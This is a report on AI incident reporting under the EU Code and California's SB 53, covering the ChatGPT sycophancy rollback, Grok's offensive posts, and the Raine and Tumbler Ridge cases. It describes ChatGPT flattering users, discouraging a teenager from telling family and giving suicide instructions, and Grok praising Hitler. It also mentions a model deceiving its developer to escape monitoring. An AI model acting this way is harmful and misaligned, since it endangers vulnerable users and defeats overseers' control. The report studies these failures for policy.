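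Companies took part voluntarily. By September 2025, 20 organisations had responded, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025). An appendix in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists a 23-page submission from Amazon. Hersey reported that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. The answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, both dated 15 April 2025, illustrate this variation.

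OpenAI wrote that it logs and tracks "significant reported incidents". It described four kinds of record:

- logs of how staff sorted and investigated the incident;
- reviews after the incident, with a root cause analysis and corrective actions;
- lessons for the relevant teams;
- records kept for internal audits and for two information security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2.

It also said it enters identified risks in a register, gives each one an owner and tracks it until it is resolved. Security, privacy, legal and product teams hear about incidents internally. Outsiders may learn of them through customer support, coordinated disclosure, occasional public posts, or "regulatory or legal disclosures, where required".

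This is much closer to the Code than anything in version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework, which has the same date as the questionnaire answers. Someone who read only the framework would have underestimated what OpenAI said it was doing.

OpenAI's answers don't explain what makes an incident significant or how long the company keeps the records. The two standards it cited concern information security, so the system may have been designed for break-ins and outages and then extended to model behaviour, or it may barely have covered model behaviour at all. OpenAI said that independent auditors examine its security at least once a year. This offers some assurance about security but doesn't show that anyone outside the company checked how it handled a harmful answer from a chatbot.

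Anthropic also answered "yes" to the question about using incident reports. When asked whether it documents the steps it takes after an incident, it again referred readers to the "Post-Deployment Monitoring" section. On sharing information about incidents, it pointed to another section of the hub and to the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. The agreement is only a partial answer because it covers flaws, threats and capabilities, and so includes an incident only if it reveals one of these.

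Even two clear answers would have been hard to compare, because there was no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). For example, OpenAI could have counted server outages while Anthropic counted banned scammers, and both could have truthfully answered "yes". The paper's own working definition includes both actual harm and near misses.

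### Western developers' silence and China's legal duties

By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. The AI Act's reporting duty had applied for three months by then, but the Act does not require companies to publish their reporting procedures.

Chinese developers already had a legal duty to report certain problems to their government under two sets of 2023 rules that the Institute cites. Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services requires providers to promptly remove unlawful content their AI generates, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the incident and any misuse by users to the relevant authorities. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, which cover AI-generated or altered media,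 require providers to remove illegal or harmful content, keep records, and report in a "timely" manner to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and other authorities.

These rules required companies to keep records and notify a government two years before the Code did, but their trigger is very different. The Institute describes the duty in Article 14 as a system for policing information and notes that it isn't directly tied to catastrophic risk. A chatbot that produced a banned article could trigger a report even if nobody was hurt, while advice that led to a death might not, unless the advice itself was unlawful. The Institute lists only these legal duties for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud and doesn't show whether the companies complied.

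### Unverified answers to the Institute's survey

The Institute also asked companies about their incident response. No outsider has verified the answers from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

OpenAI said it had formal incident response plans for key areas of its operations, including plans specific to AI safety incidents, which it was still improving. The plans set thresholds for escalation and named response leads, and staff from different departments took turns being on call. It also said it could quickly roll a model back to an older version worldwide, or restrict functions such as tool use. As evidence, it cited the withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. These measures go well beyond its safety framework, which had promised on-call staff only for security.

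Z.ai's claims were more specific. It said it could roll back to an earlier model everywhere within 12 hours and had tested this in the previous year, including for models used only by its own staff. It reported at least one full live emergency drill in the same period, a written response plan with a named incident commander, and staff on duty around the clock. It also claimed to have a 24-hour communication protocol with government agencies for particular risks, such as biological threats and cyberattacks.

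If that is accurate, Z.ai had made arrangements with its government that the four Western frameworks didn't mention, and had kept up the kind of drill that OpenAI had chosen to "deprioritize" in April 2025. But a company has a reason to give favorable answers in a survey that rates its safety, and Z.ai provided no drill report or date that an outsider could check. The drill could also have taken place before or after the Code was published in July 2025, because the 12 months before the survey include that date. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update came before the Code was published, and users could see it happen.

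## Chatbot failures and escalation decisions, April to July 2025

In the eleven weeks before the experts delivered the Code on 10 July 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and xAI twice had to stop its chatbot Grok from posting racial conspiracy theories or praise for Hitler. Two more cases from that spring became public later. A teenager in California died by suicide in April after discussing it with ChatGPT, and in June OpenAI banned a user in Canada who later killed eight people. Staff or software had apparently detected a warning in several of these cases, but the companies had no settled rule for how to respond.

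### Why OpenAI released a flattering update

OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's manner partly through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers with a set of reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. According to the second of OpenAI's two postmortems, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

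Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But some expert testers who had talked to the model thought it "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery, so managers had to weigh the good results against a few testers' impressions. They went with the results and released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

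Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) and their New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees said that people in the trial of the new version were more likely to come back every day, a measure that had become important to the company.

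OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never entered the formal test results. In that case, the warning existed in writing but not in a form that had much influence on the decision.

There had been signs in March, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The company was lucky that these users wrote to its chief executive, who asked a few senior colleagues to look into it.

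### Five days to undo the update

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving acceptably, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours, to avoid causing new faults. The fault lasted about five days from the start of the release, and OpenAI took roughly two of those days to decide it was serious.

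The rollback did not remove all of the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said on X made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. In August, the company released a less validating default model, GPT-5.

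OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first postmortem, came out on 29 April. It blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training, more testing by users and broader evaluations. It did not mention the testers' doubts. The second, on 2 May, disclosed them and made more specific commitments:

- problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even if the metrics looked good;
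- sycophancy tests would become part of the release process;
- some updates would go first to volunteers;
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's postmortem is unusually frank, since few companies volunteer that managers went ahead despite doubts from the company's own experts. But nearly all the changes concern the decision to release a model. OpenAI did not say what level of complaints or what kind of harm to users would make it withdraw one.

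### An unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

xAI's Grok answers people who mention it in posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it answered unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, gave the cause as an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the company's review process for prompts.

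Users and journalists noticed the posts immediately, but it is not known when xAI did. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it published its explanation late on 15 May. Deleting the posts was reasonable, but it removed public evidence of what Grok had written. xAI did not say whether it had kept copies or who had changed the prompt.

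xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed. The failure had a precedent. In February, users had found that Grok's instructions briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed a recently hired employee and reversed that change too, but three months later it was still possible for one person to rewrite the prompt unchecked.

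### Grok's antisemitic posts

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, another change to Grok's software reactivated old instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering, keep its reply engaging and not be afraid of offending "politically correct" people. Over the next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and, as Jewish Insider reported, gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's home and sexually assaulting him.

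xAI's account appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating. It ran "ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changes, and so identified the lines responsible. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Less than two months earlier, xAI had promised a monitoring team that would work day and night. It isn't clear whether that team existed by July, or whether the worst posts appeared overnight or only during the day. In either case, xAI kept the chatbot running for some hours after noticing the problem.

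xAI published its full explanation late on Friday 11 July, the day after the Code came out. In August, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that the fault lay in the software connecting Grok to X, not in the underlying model, and that the company had added tests before release. She also wrote that xAI carried out "extensive evaluations" before any update. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025) had asked in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. If the July change was unintended, as Lim wrote, it may not have gone through those tests.

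The European Commission became involved through a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reported that Poland's digital minister asked the Commission on 9 July to investigate under the act. On 10 July, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euronews (2025) that officials were in touch with X. The Commission then summoned xAI's representatives to a technical meeting on 15 July, according to the Geraldton Guardian. There is no public sign that xAI itself had notified the Commission, and a notice was less necessary than it would be for harm in private conversations because the chatbot's posts were public.

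### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By March 2025 he was talking to it about suicide, and he died by suicide in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions on a method. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August.

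The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, some with very high confidence, and that nobody intervened. The Times reporting makes this plausible but does not prove it. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, which US law requires companies to report. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. If both accounts are right, the software flagged the messages, but no employee was responsible for acting on the flags.

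In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product, since its terms forbid users to seek advice about suicide (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). It also argued that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had been having suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his calls for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the chatbot the way it was programmed to act.

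The chat logs that OpenAI submitted are sealed, so outsiders can't check which side describes them more fairly. OpenAI's arguments about the cause of the death don't settle whether anyone should have responded to the flags. After the family sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and it can alert parents if their child indicates a plan to harm themselves. In early November 2026, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* listed the case among a growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI but gave no outcome.

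### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia. Safety staff had flagged the user's prompts describing gun violence, and the company had reviewed the case internally, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*. OpenAI did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, five of them students at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide.

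CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that OpenAI came forward after the shooting and confirmed that its staff had flagged the user. The company also admitted that the user had got around the ban with a second account. Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived with life-altering injuries, has said that 12 employees wanted to contact the Canadian authorities. Edmonds is suing the company, and as of April 2026 no court had tested the families' claims. Altman apologised that month for not notifying the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient".

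The contents of the conversations are still mostly secret. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said that OpenAI had refused to show them to the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The public knows that employees found the conversations alarming, but it can't judge how specific the threat was.

Survivors and witnesses announced 30 new lawsuits in early September 2026, which Eby blamed on OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On 21 September, British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. The province accuses them of negligence, selling a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", and asserts that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the deaths (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).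 As of July 2026, the Canadian police were still investigating and a coroner's inquest had yet to take place.

*OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the court on 18 November 2026 that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn authorities about a patient's credible threats of violence. OpenAI's situation differs from a therapist's in ways that help the company, because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to assess danger. It helps the company less that its own staff had read these conversations and made a judgment about them.

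### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

None of the four safety frameworks described earlier included criteria for reporting a user to the police. OpenAI explained its practice in a blog post on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines' lawsuit became public. A small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others, and could refer a case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

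After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said that the account it had banned in June 2025 had not met its threshold for referral to police, because its staff had not identified a credible or imminent plan. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the company may have been right that violence wasn't imminent. But police can also help when a threat isn't imminent, such as by talking to the family or checking whether there are guns in the house.

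In late February 2026, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its referral criteria more flexible and no longer required the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The company had also brought in experts on mental health and behaviour for difficult cases, and said it would have reported the account under the new rules. This is a substantial change, but the company still decides how much risk warrants a referral, and no outsider checks the cases it chooses not to refer.

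### Arguments against telling the police sooner

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else. Some might stop if they believed that sharing a dark thought could lead to a police visit, and a person considering suicide might lose one of the few places where they talk about it. A police visit can also go badly, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. A novelist, a worried parent and a future killer may all ask about a shooting in similar words.

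ChatGPT has so many users that even accurate screening would flag many harmless people. It had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Suppose one in a million of them, or 800 people, is planning serious violence, and that software catches all 800 and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 800,000 harmless people, and only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. If human reviewers cleared 99% of the harmless people and never missed a dangerous one, the company would still report about 8,000 harmless people to the police along with the 800. The real numbers are unknown, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Very few of them would be a danger to anyone else.

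These are good arguments against automatic reports. They are weaker in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where staff had already reviewed the conversations and the company had considered them serious enough to close the account. A ban alone does little, since the user can open another account. The police may also know things that the company doesn't. They had reportedly been in contact with the shooter's family before over mental health and firearms, and a weak signal from ChatGPT might have looked much stronger next to that record. OpenAI had made a similar mistake in 2023, when its executives judged the hacker in its internal forum to be harmless without asking the FBI.

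Edmonds suspects that OpenAI instead feared its profits would suffer if users realized they were not anonymous. No public evidence confirms or rules this out. The alerts to parents show that a company can notify someone other than the police. This avoids some of the danger of a police visit, but an alert can also expose a teenager to an abusive parent.

### Which cases would be serious incidents?

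The duty to report to the AI Office began to apply on 2 August 2025, after all of these events except the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Every case in the table is assessed as if the duty had already applied. The assessments are tentative because neither a court nor the AI Office has ruled on any of the cases.

| Case | Relevant harm in Article 3(49) | Main difficulty | Serious incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
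| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Serious harm to health | No publicly known illness or death traced to the withdrawn version | Probably a near miss at most |
| Grok, May 2025 | Fundamental rights | Offensive and misleading posts, but no clear breach of an obligation | Probably not |
| Grok, July 2025 | Fundamental rights | Whether the interference was large and significant enough | Arguable |
| Adam Raine | Death | Whether ChatGPT led to the death, even indirectly | Probably, at least as a suspected one |
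| Tumbler Ridge | Deaths | What ChatGPT contributed to the attack | Depends on the conversations |

The GPT-4o update is hard to assess because the harm may have begun before it and continued after. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. A serious psychological illness can count as serious harm under the Act. But the updated version was in use for only a few days before OpenAI withdrew it, and an investigator would have to know which version each person had used. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the update as endorsing harmful ideas, which makes later harm more plausible, but it doesn't identify a victim.

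The Polish minister wrote of abuses of EU citizens' fundamental rights in connection with Grok's antisemitic posts. xAI could answer that the model itself had worked normally, as Lim told Congress. That defence would help little under the final Code, because the test is whether the model was involved, not whether it malfunctioned, and Grok's model wrote the posts.

Causation is hardest to establish in the two cases that ended in deaths. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems asks whether the harm would have happened, or probably would have happened, without the AI system, and nobody can test that directly in Adam Raine's case. OpenAI can point to his long history of suicidal thoughts. His parents can reply that a vulnerable person may survive for years until something makes the danger worse, and that the definition of a serious incident includes the word "indirectly" to cover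 such cases.

Whether a chatbot caused a death may have different answers for different deaths in the same event. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* covers a case in which a man killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let a separate federal lawsuit over the son's death go ahead, reasoning that whether ChatGPT's behaviour caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. The ruling was procedural, and he did not decide either question.

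The Code avoids some of this difficulty because a company must report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. OpenAI might therefore have had to report Adam's death within ten days of connecting it to his chats, while still denying in court that ChatGPT caused it. Company lawyers would probably dislike this, since the Code's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing doesn't bind a jury in California. It is also unclear whether the duty covers deaths outside the EU, because the definition of a serious incident doesn't specify where the harm must happen.

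The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits make two claims about causation. The first is that ChatGPT encouraged or helped the shooter, which would fit the legal definition if the chats support it. The second is that OpenAI could have prevented the deaths by calling the police. This accuses the company's staff and doesn't by itself describe an incident or malfunction of an AI system. In June 2025, when a warning could still have helped, nobody had been hurt, and the Code would not have required a report about a flagged conversation about violence. A voluntary report would have gone to the AI Office, which is not a police force, whereas British Columbia says a call to the Canadian police could have prevented the shooting.

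## What developers and the Commission added after July 2025

The Code lists what companies must report about a serious incident but doesn't include a form. The European Commission published one on 4 November 2025, three months after the reporting duty began to apply. In the following months OpenAI and Anthropic released new documents about how they handle incidents, and a reporting law took effect in California, where both companies are based.

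### The Commission's reporting template

The template's fields follow Commitment 9, and companies can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). The table lists the fields in the order used in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal. The last column is an assessment of where a developer is likely to struggle.

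| Field | Due in | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates, or the best approximation | First report | The harm may have begun long before anybody connected it to a model |
| Harm, and the victim or affected group | First report | The developer sees the chats, but the police, a hospital or another company knows the victim |
| Chain of events, direct or indirect | First report | The developer often knows only the part that involved its model |
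| Model involved | First report | Little, unless another business has modified the model or built it into a product |
| Available evidence | First report | The company describes the material that shows its model's involvement, so officials may have to ask for the material itself |
| Response, taken or planned | First report | The company may still be deciding |
| Recommendation to the authorities | First report | The company may not have one |
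| Root cause analysis | Final report | It covers the inputs as well as the outputs, so the logs must still exist |
| Related patterns, such as near misses | Final report | It depends on what the company's monitoring has picked up |

None of these fields is for the date the company learned that its model was involved, and act legal doesn't mention a separate field for it. The deadline runs from that date. Without it, an official can see when a person died and when the report arrived, but can't tell whether the company took ten days or six weeks to file it.

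act legal also remarks that one would expect a field for the report's status (initial, intermediate or final), which suggests that the template has none. This is a small fault in a short case. But an incident that takes half a year to resolve produces a first report, about six updates and a final report, and the officials would have to put them in order themselves.

The Commission had already drafted a form with both features for a different group of companies, providers of high-risk systems. It opened a consultation on the template and accompanying guidance on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has separate boxes for the date and time of detection, the date the company realised it had to report, the type of report, and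 a reference number from the authority. The two dates let a regulator see how long a company took to recognise an incident and how long it took to write it up.

A developer that sells a high-risk product built on its own model could end up using both forms, because one event might require a report to a national authority under Article 73 and another to the AI Office under Article 55. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* advises companies under both regimes to align their processes where possible.

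act legal mentions two further rules that make the system more practical. Companies may group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. If the criminals who broke into the freight company had used the same method on two other firms, the developer could describe all three attacks together, but the first one would set the date. And the five-year period for keeping records runs from the date of the document or the date of the incident, whichever is later. A company that writes an analysis two years after a death must therefore keep it until at least seven years after the death.

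### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents more extensively than the developers' other later texts. It is both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. The older Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside it as OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks.

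The new document sets a lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. That is still far above the one death that triggers a report in the EU, so Section 2.6, on incidents, matters more here than the definition of risk.

OpenAI says in section 2.6 that it maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers several types of incident, including those the company must report by law. A separate cybersecurity plan may also cover some reportable incidents. The company describes the definitions in the AI safety plan as "optimized for operational decision-making", which presumably means that staff can start responding before a lawyer has decided whether a statute applies. This is sensible, because engineers shouldn't have to interpret Article 3(49) before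 raising an alarm.

The process starts with detection. OpenAI lists these channels:

- automated monitoring;
- employees who escalate a concern;
- feedback from users, including support tickets and external reporting forms;
- regulators or the press;
- reviews of activity on and off OpenAI's own platforms.

In the next step, triage, staff assess whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, decide its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams then contain the incident where necessary and determine its root cause, scope and impact. After the investigation, OpenAI takes longer-term steps to address the causes and "may" write a retrospective "if needed" to record lessons and unfinished work.

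In the last step, OpenAI checks whether any law requires a report and whether it should contact someone outside the company for another reason, such as a voluntary commitment. If the incident is reportable, the company gathers the relevant information and sends it to the authorities by the deadline.

Under other parts of the document, a serious incident can lead OpenAI to reassess a model's risks and update the report it prepares on that model under the EU rules. OpenAI's yearly review of the framework also considers incidents elsewhere in the industry. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, so the company now has a named European entity responsible for complying with the Code. OpenAI's Irish company didn't exist yet when OpenAI had to notify regulators of the ChatGPT data leak in March 2023.

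### What OpenAI doesn't publish about its plan

OpenAI keeps the plan internal and doesn't publish its definition of an AI safety incident or its severity levels. It doesn't say who decides at each step, how long staff may take, or how long the company keeps the records, and it mentions no drills. Near misses don't appear in section 2.6 either, although the plan's broad scope may include them.

The most important omission is the definition of a potential incident. If the Raine family's account is right, software flagged Adam's messages and nobody acted on the flags. Automated monitoring is now an official channel, and the plan has procedures for notifying the right team. But outsiders can't read the definition, so they can't tell whether a series of flags about self-harm would count as a potential incident or as ordinary work for the moderation software.

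OpenAI also leaves unclear whether its legal check would begin before an investigation ends. It writes that it will take the information for a report from "the investigation and remediation phase", but an investigation may take weeks, and the Code's first deadline can be as short as two days. OpenAI may well run the check in parallel with the investigation, as its promise to meet the required deadlines implies, but it does not say who starts the countdown to a deadline, or when.

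Section 2.6 also leaves out the escalation thresholds and on-call rotations that OpenAI described to the Future of Life Institute in 2025. In the institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI also says that its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams coordinate closely during a response, and that it has used lessons from past incidents to update its plans. So some version of these plans existed by the autumn of 2025, but it is unknown whether OpenAI wrote the first version before or after the Code.

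### How Anthropic separated its safety policy from its legal duties

Anthropic instead put its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, which it published on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail such plans, and that the plans cover how it would respond to a safety incident. In its announcement, Anthropic praised the law for balancing strong safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protections with flexibility for developers.

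The Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, appears to cover incidents less fully than before, although reporting them became a legal duty during the same year. In section 7.1 of version 2.2, Anthropic promised procedures and exercises for incident scenarios. The eight governance measures in version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, don't include them. Anthropic explains in that version that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it will deal with additional regulatory requirements in other documents. It may have moved the procedures and exercises to the compliance framework or to an internal manual.

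Anthropic kept noncompliance reports, with some changes. Staff can now choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, even those Anthropic could not substantiate. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it promptly notifies the board and "may" tell the public. As in July 2025, these rules cover breaches of Anthropic's own policy.

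Version 3.4 also describes an ambitious plan to reach what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development. Anthropic would collect logs of all critical development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or models. This would help with the problem the Code's drafters described, that evidence is scattered or overwritten before anyone needs it. The logs would help to reconstruct an incident inside the company, but not a conversation between Claude and a distressed customer, because the plan covers only Anthropic's own systems.

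### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their safety frameworks after the reporting duty began to apply, but the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at either company. The Institute credited version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework with a commitment on notifying governments, but the company's assessment of a model triggers that commitment, as it did in version 2.0. The commitment therefore doesn't require Google DeepMind to tell a government when a user is injured.

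The Institute didn't rate Amazon or Microsoft. Microsoft had already invited reports of serious incidents in its February 2025 framework. Any of these companies may have told the AI Office more than it told the public, but OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company can publish at least an outline.

### METR's sample framework

METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' frameworks, published a detailed example of such an outline. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template that anyone may copy, written from the perspective of an invented developer. METR based the first version, published in April, on the third draft of the Code. It later revised the template to match the final text and last updated it on 13 August 2025.

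In the sample's section on "serious incident response readiness", which is little more than a page long, the invented company adopts Commitment 9 almost clause by clause, including the outside sources it will search, the deadlines and the period for keeping records.

METR also assigns responsibility for responding to serious incidents, which OpenAI doesn't do in section 2.6. In the sample, the head of research, the head of product or a similar executive manages the response, and a chief risk officer or another manager outside those departments supports and monitors the work. The executive in charge has the authority to withdraw a product, but their own results will suffer if it is withdrawn.

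One phrase in METR's sample departs from the Code. The sample starts the deadline when the company becomes aware of a known or reasonably likely "causal relationship" between its model and the incident, while the final Code refers to the model's involvement. A developer that copied METR's wording might start counting later than the AI Office would. METR warns that the sample may not fully follow the Code and doesn't necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

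The sample is useful mainly as a comparison. Nothing in its incident section would help an attacker or a competitor, so secrecy doesn't explain why OpenAI left the deadlines and the retention period out of its own document. Repeating the Code adds nothing for a regulator who already has it, but customers, users and victims' families are less likely to have read Commitment 9.

### California's SB 53

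California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large ones must publish a framework on catastrophic risk. METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide to such laws, lists four kinds of incident with a deadline of 15 days from discovery:

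- a death or injury from loss of control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the statute requires the developer to report it to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

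The law overlaps with the Code less than the similar vocabulary suggests. The table applies both to some invented events.

| Event | First report under the Code | Report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's advice contributes to one user's death | 10 days | Probably none, because the model was not out of control |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | 5 days | None |
| Criminals use a model to break into a company and copy its records | 5 days | None, unless the damage is catastrophic |
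| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Probably none, unless it also copies its weights out | 15 days |

California requires more for the fourth event. A model that tricks its developer hasn't necessarily harmed a person, property or the environment, so the event is hard to fit into Article 3(49). In the other three, a developer could have to report to the AI Office within days without having to report to California. The 24-hour rule also would not have covered OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, because a user's conversations about gun violence are not one of the four kinds of incident.

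Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of the bill that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". That was accurate for publishing a framework, but public documents provide little support for the claim about incident reporting, because none of the four leading frameworks in July 2025 included a promise to report an incident to any government.

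SB 53 also gives companies a reason to keep their published commitments vague. According to METR, the commitments in a developer's published framework are legally binding, and breaking one can bring a fine of up to $1 million. If OpenAI had committed to assessing every potential incident within 12 hours, it would risk a fine whenever an assessment took longer. This may explain why section 2.6 contains procedures but no numbers. The remedy is for the law to set the numbers itself, as both SB 53 and the Code do for reports to authorities.

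### Why the Code can't take all the credit

Some of what OpenAI and Anthropic published after July 2025 appears to respond to California's SB 53 rather than to the Code. OpenAI titled section 2.6 of its framework "Critical safety incident identification and response", using California's term. The EU's term, "serious incident", appears elsewhere in the framework but not in that section. Anthropic published its compliance framework less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and the announcement is about SB 53.

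The Code's influence is easier to see in other parts of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, with exceptions that match the Code's, and it cites the Code's appendix for one of those exceptions. But the underlying duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which would have applied even without the Code.

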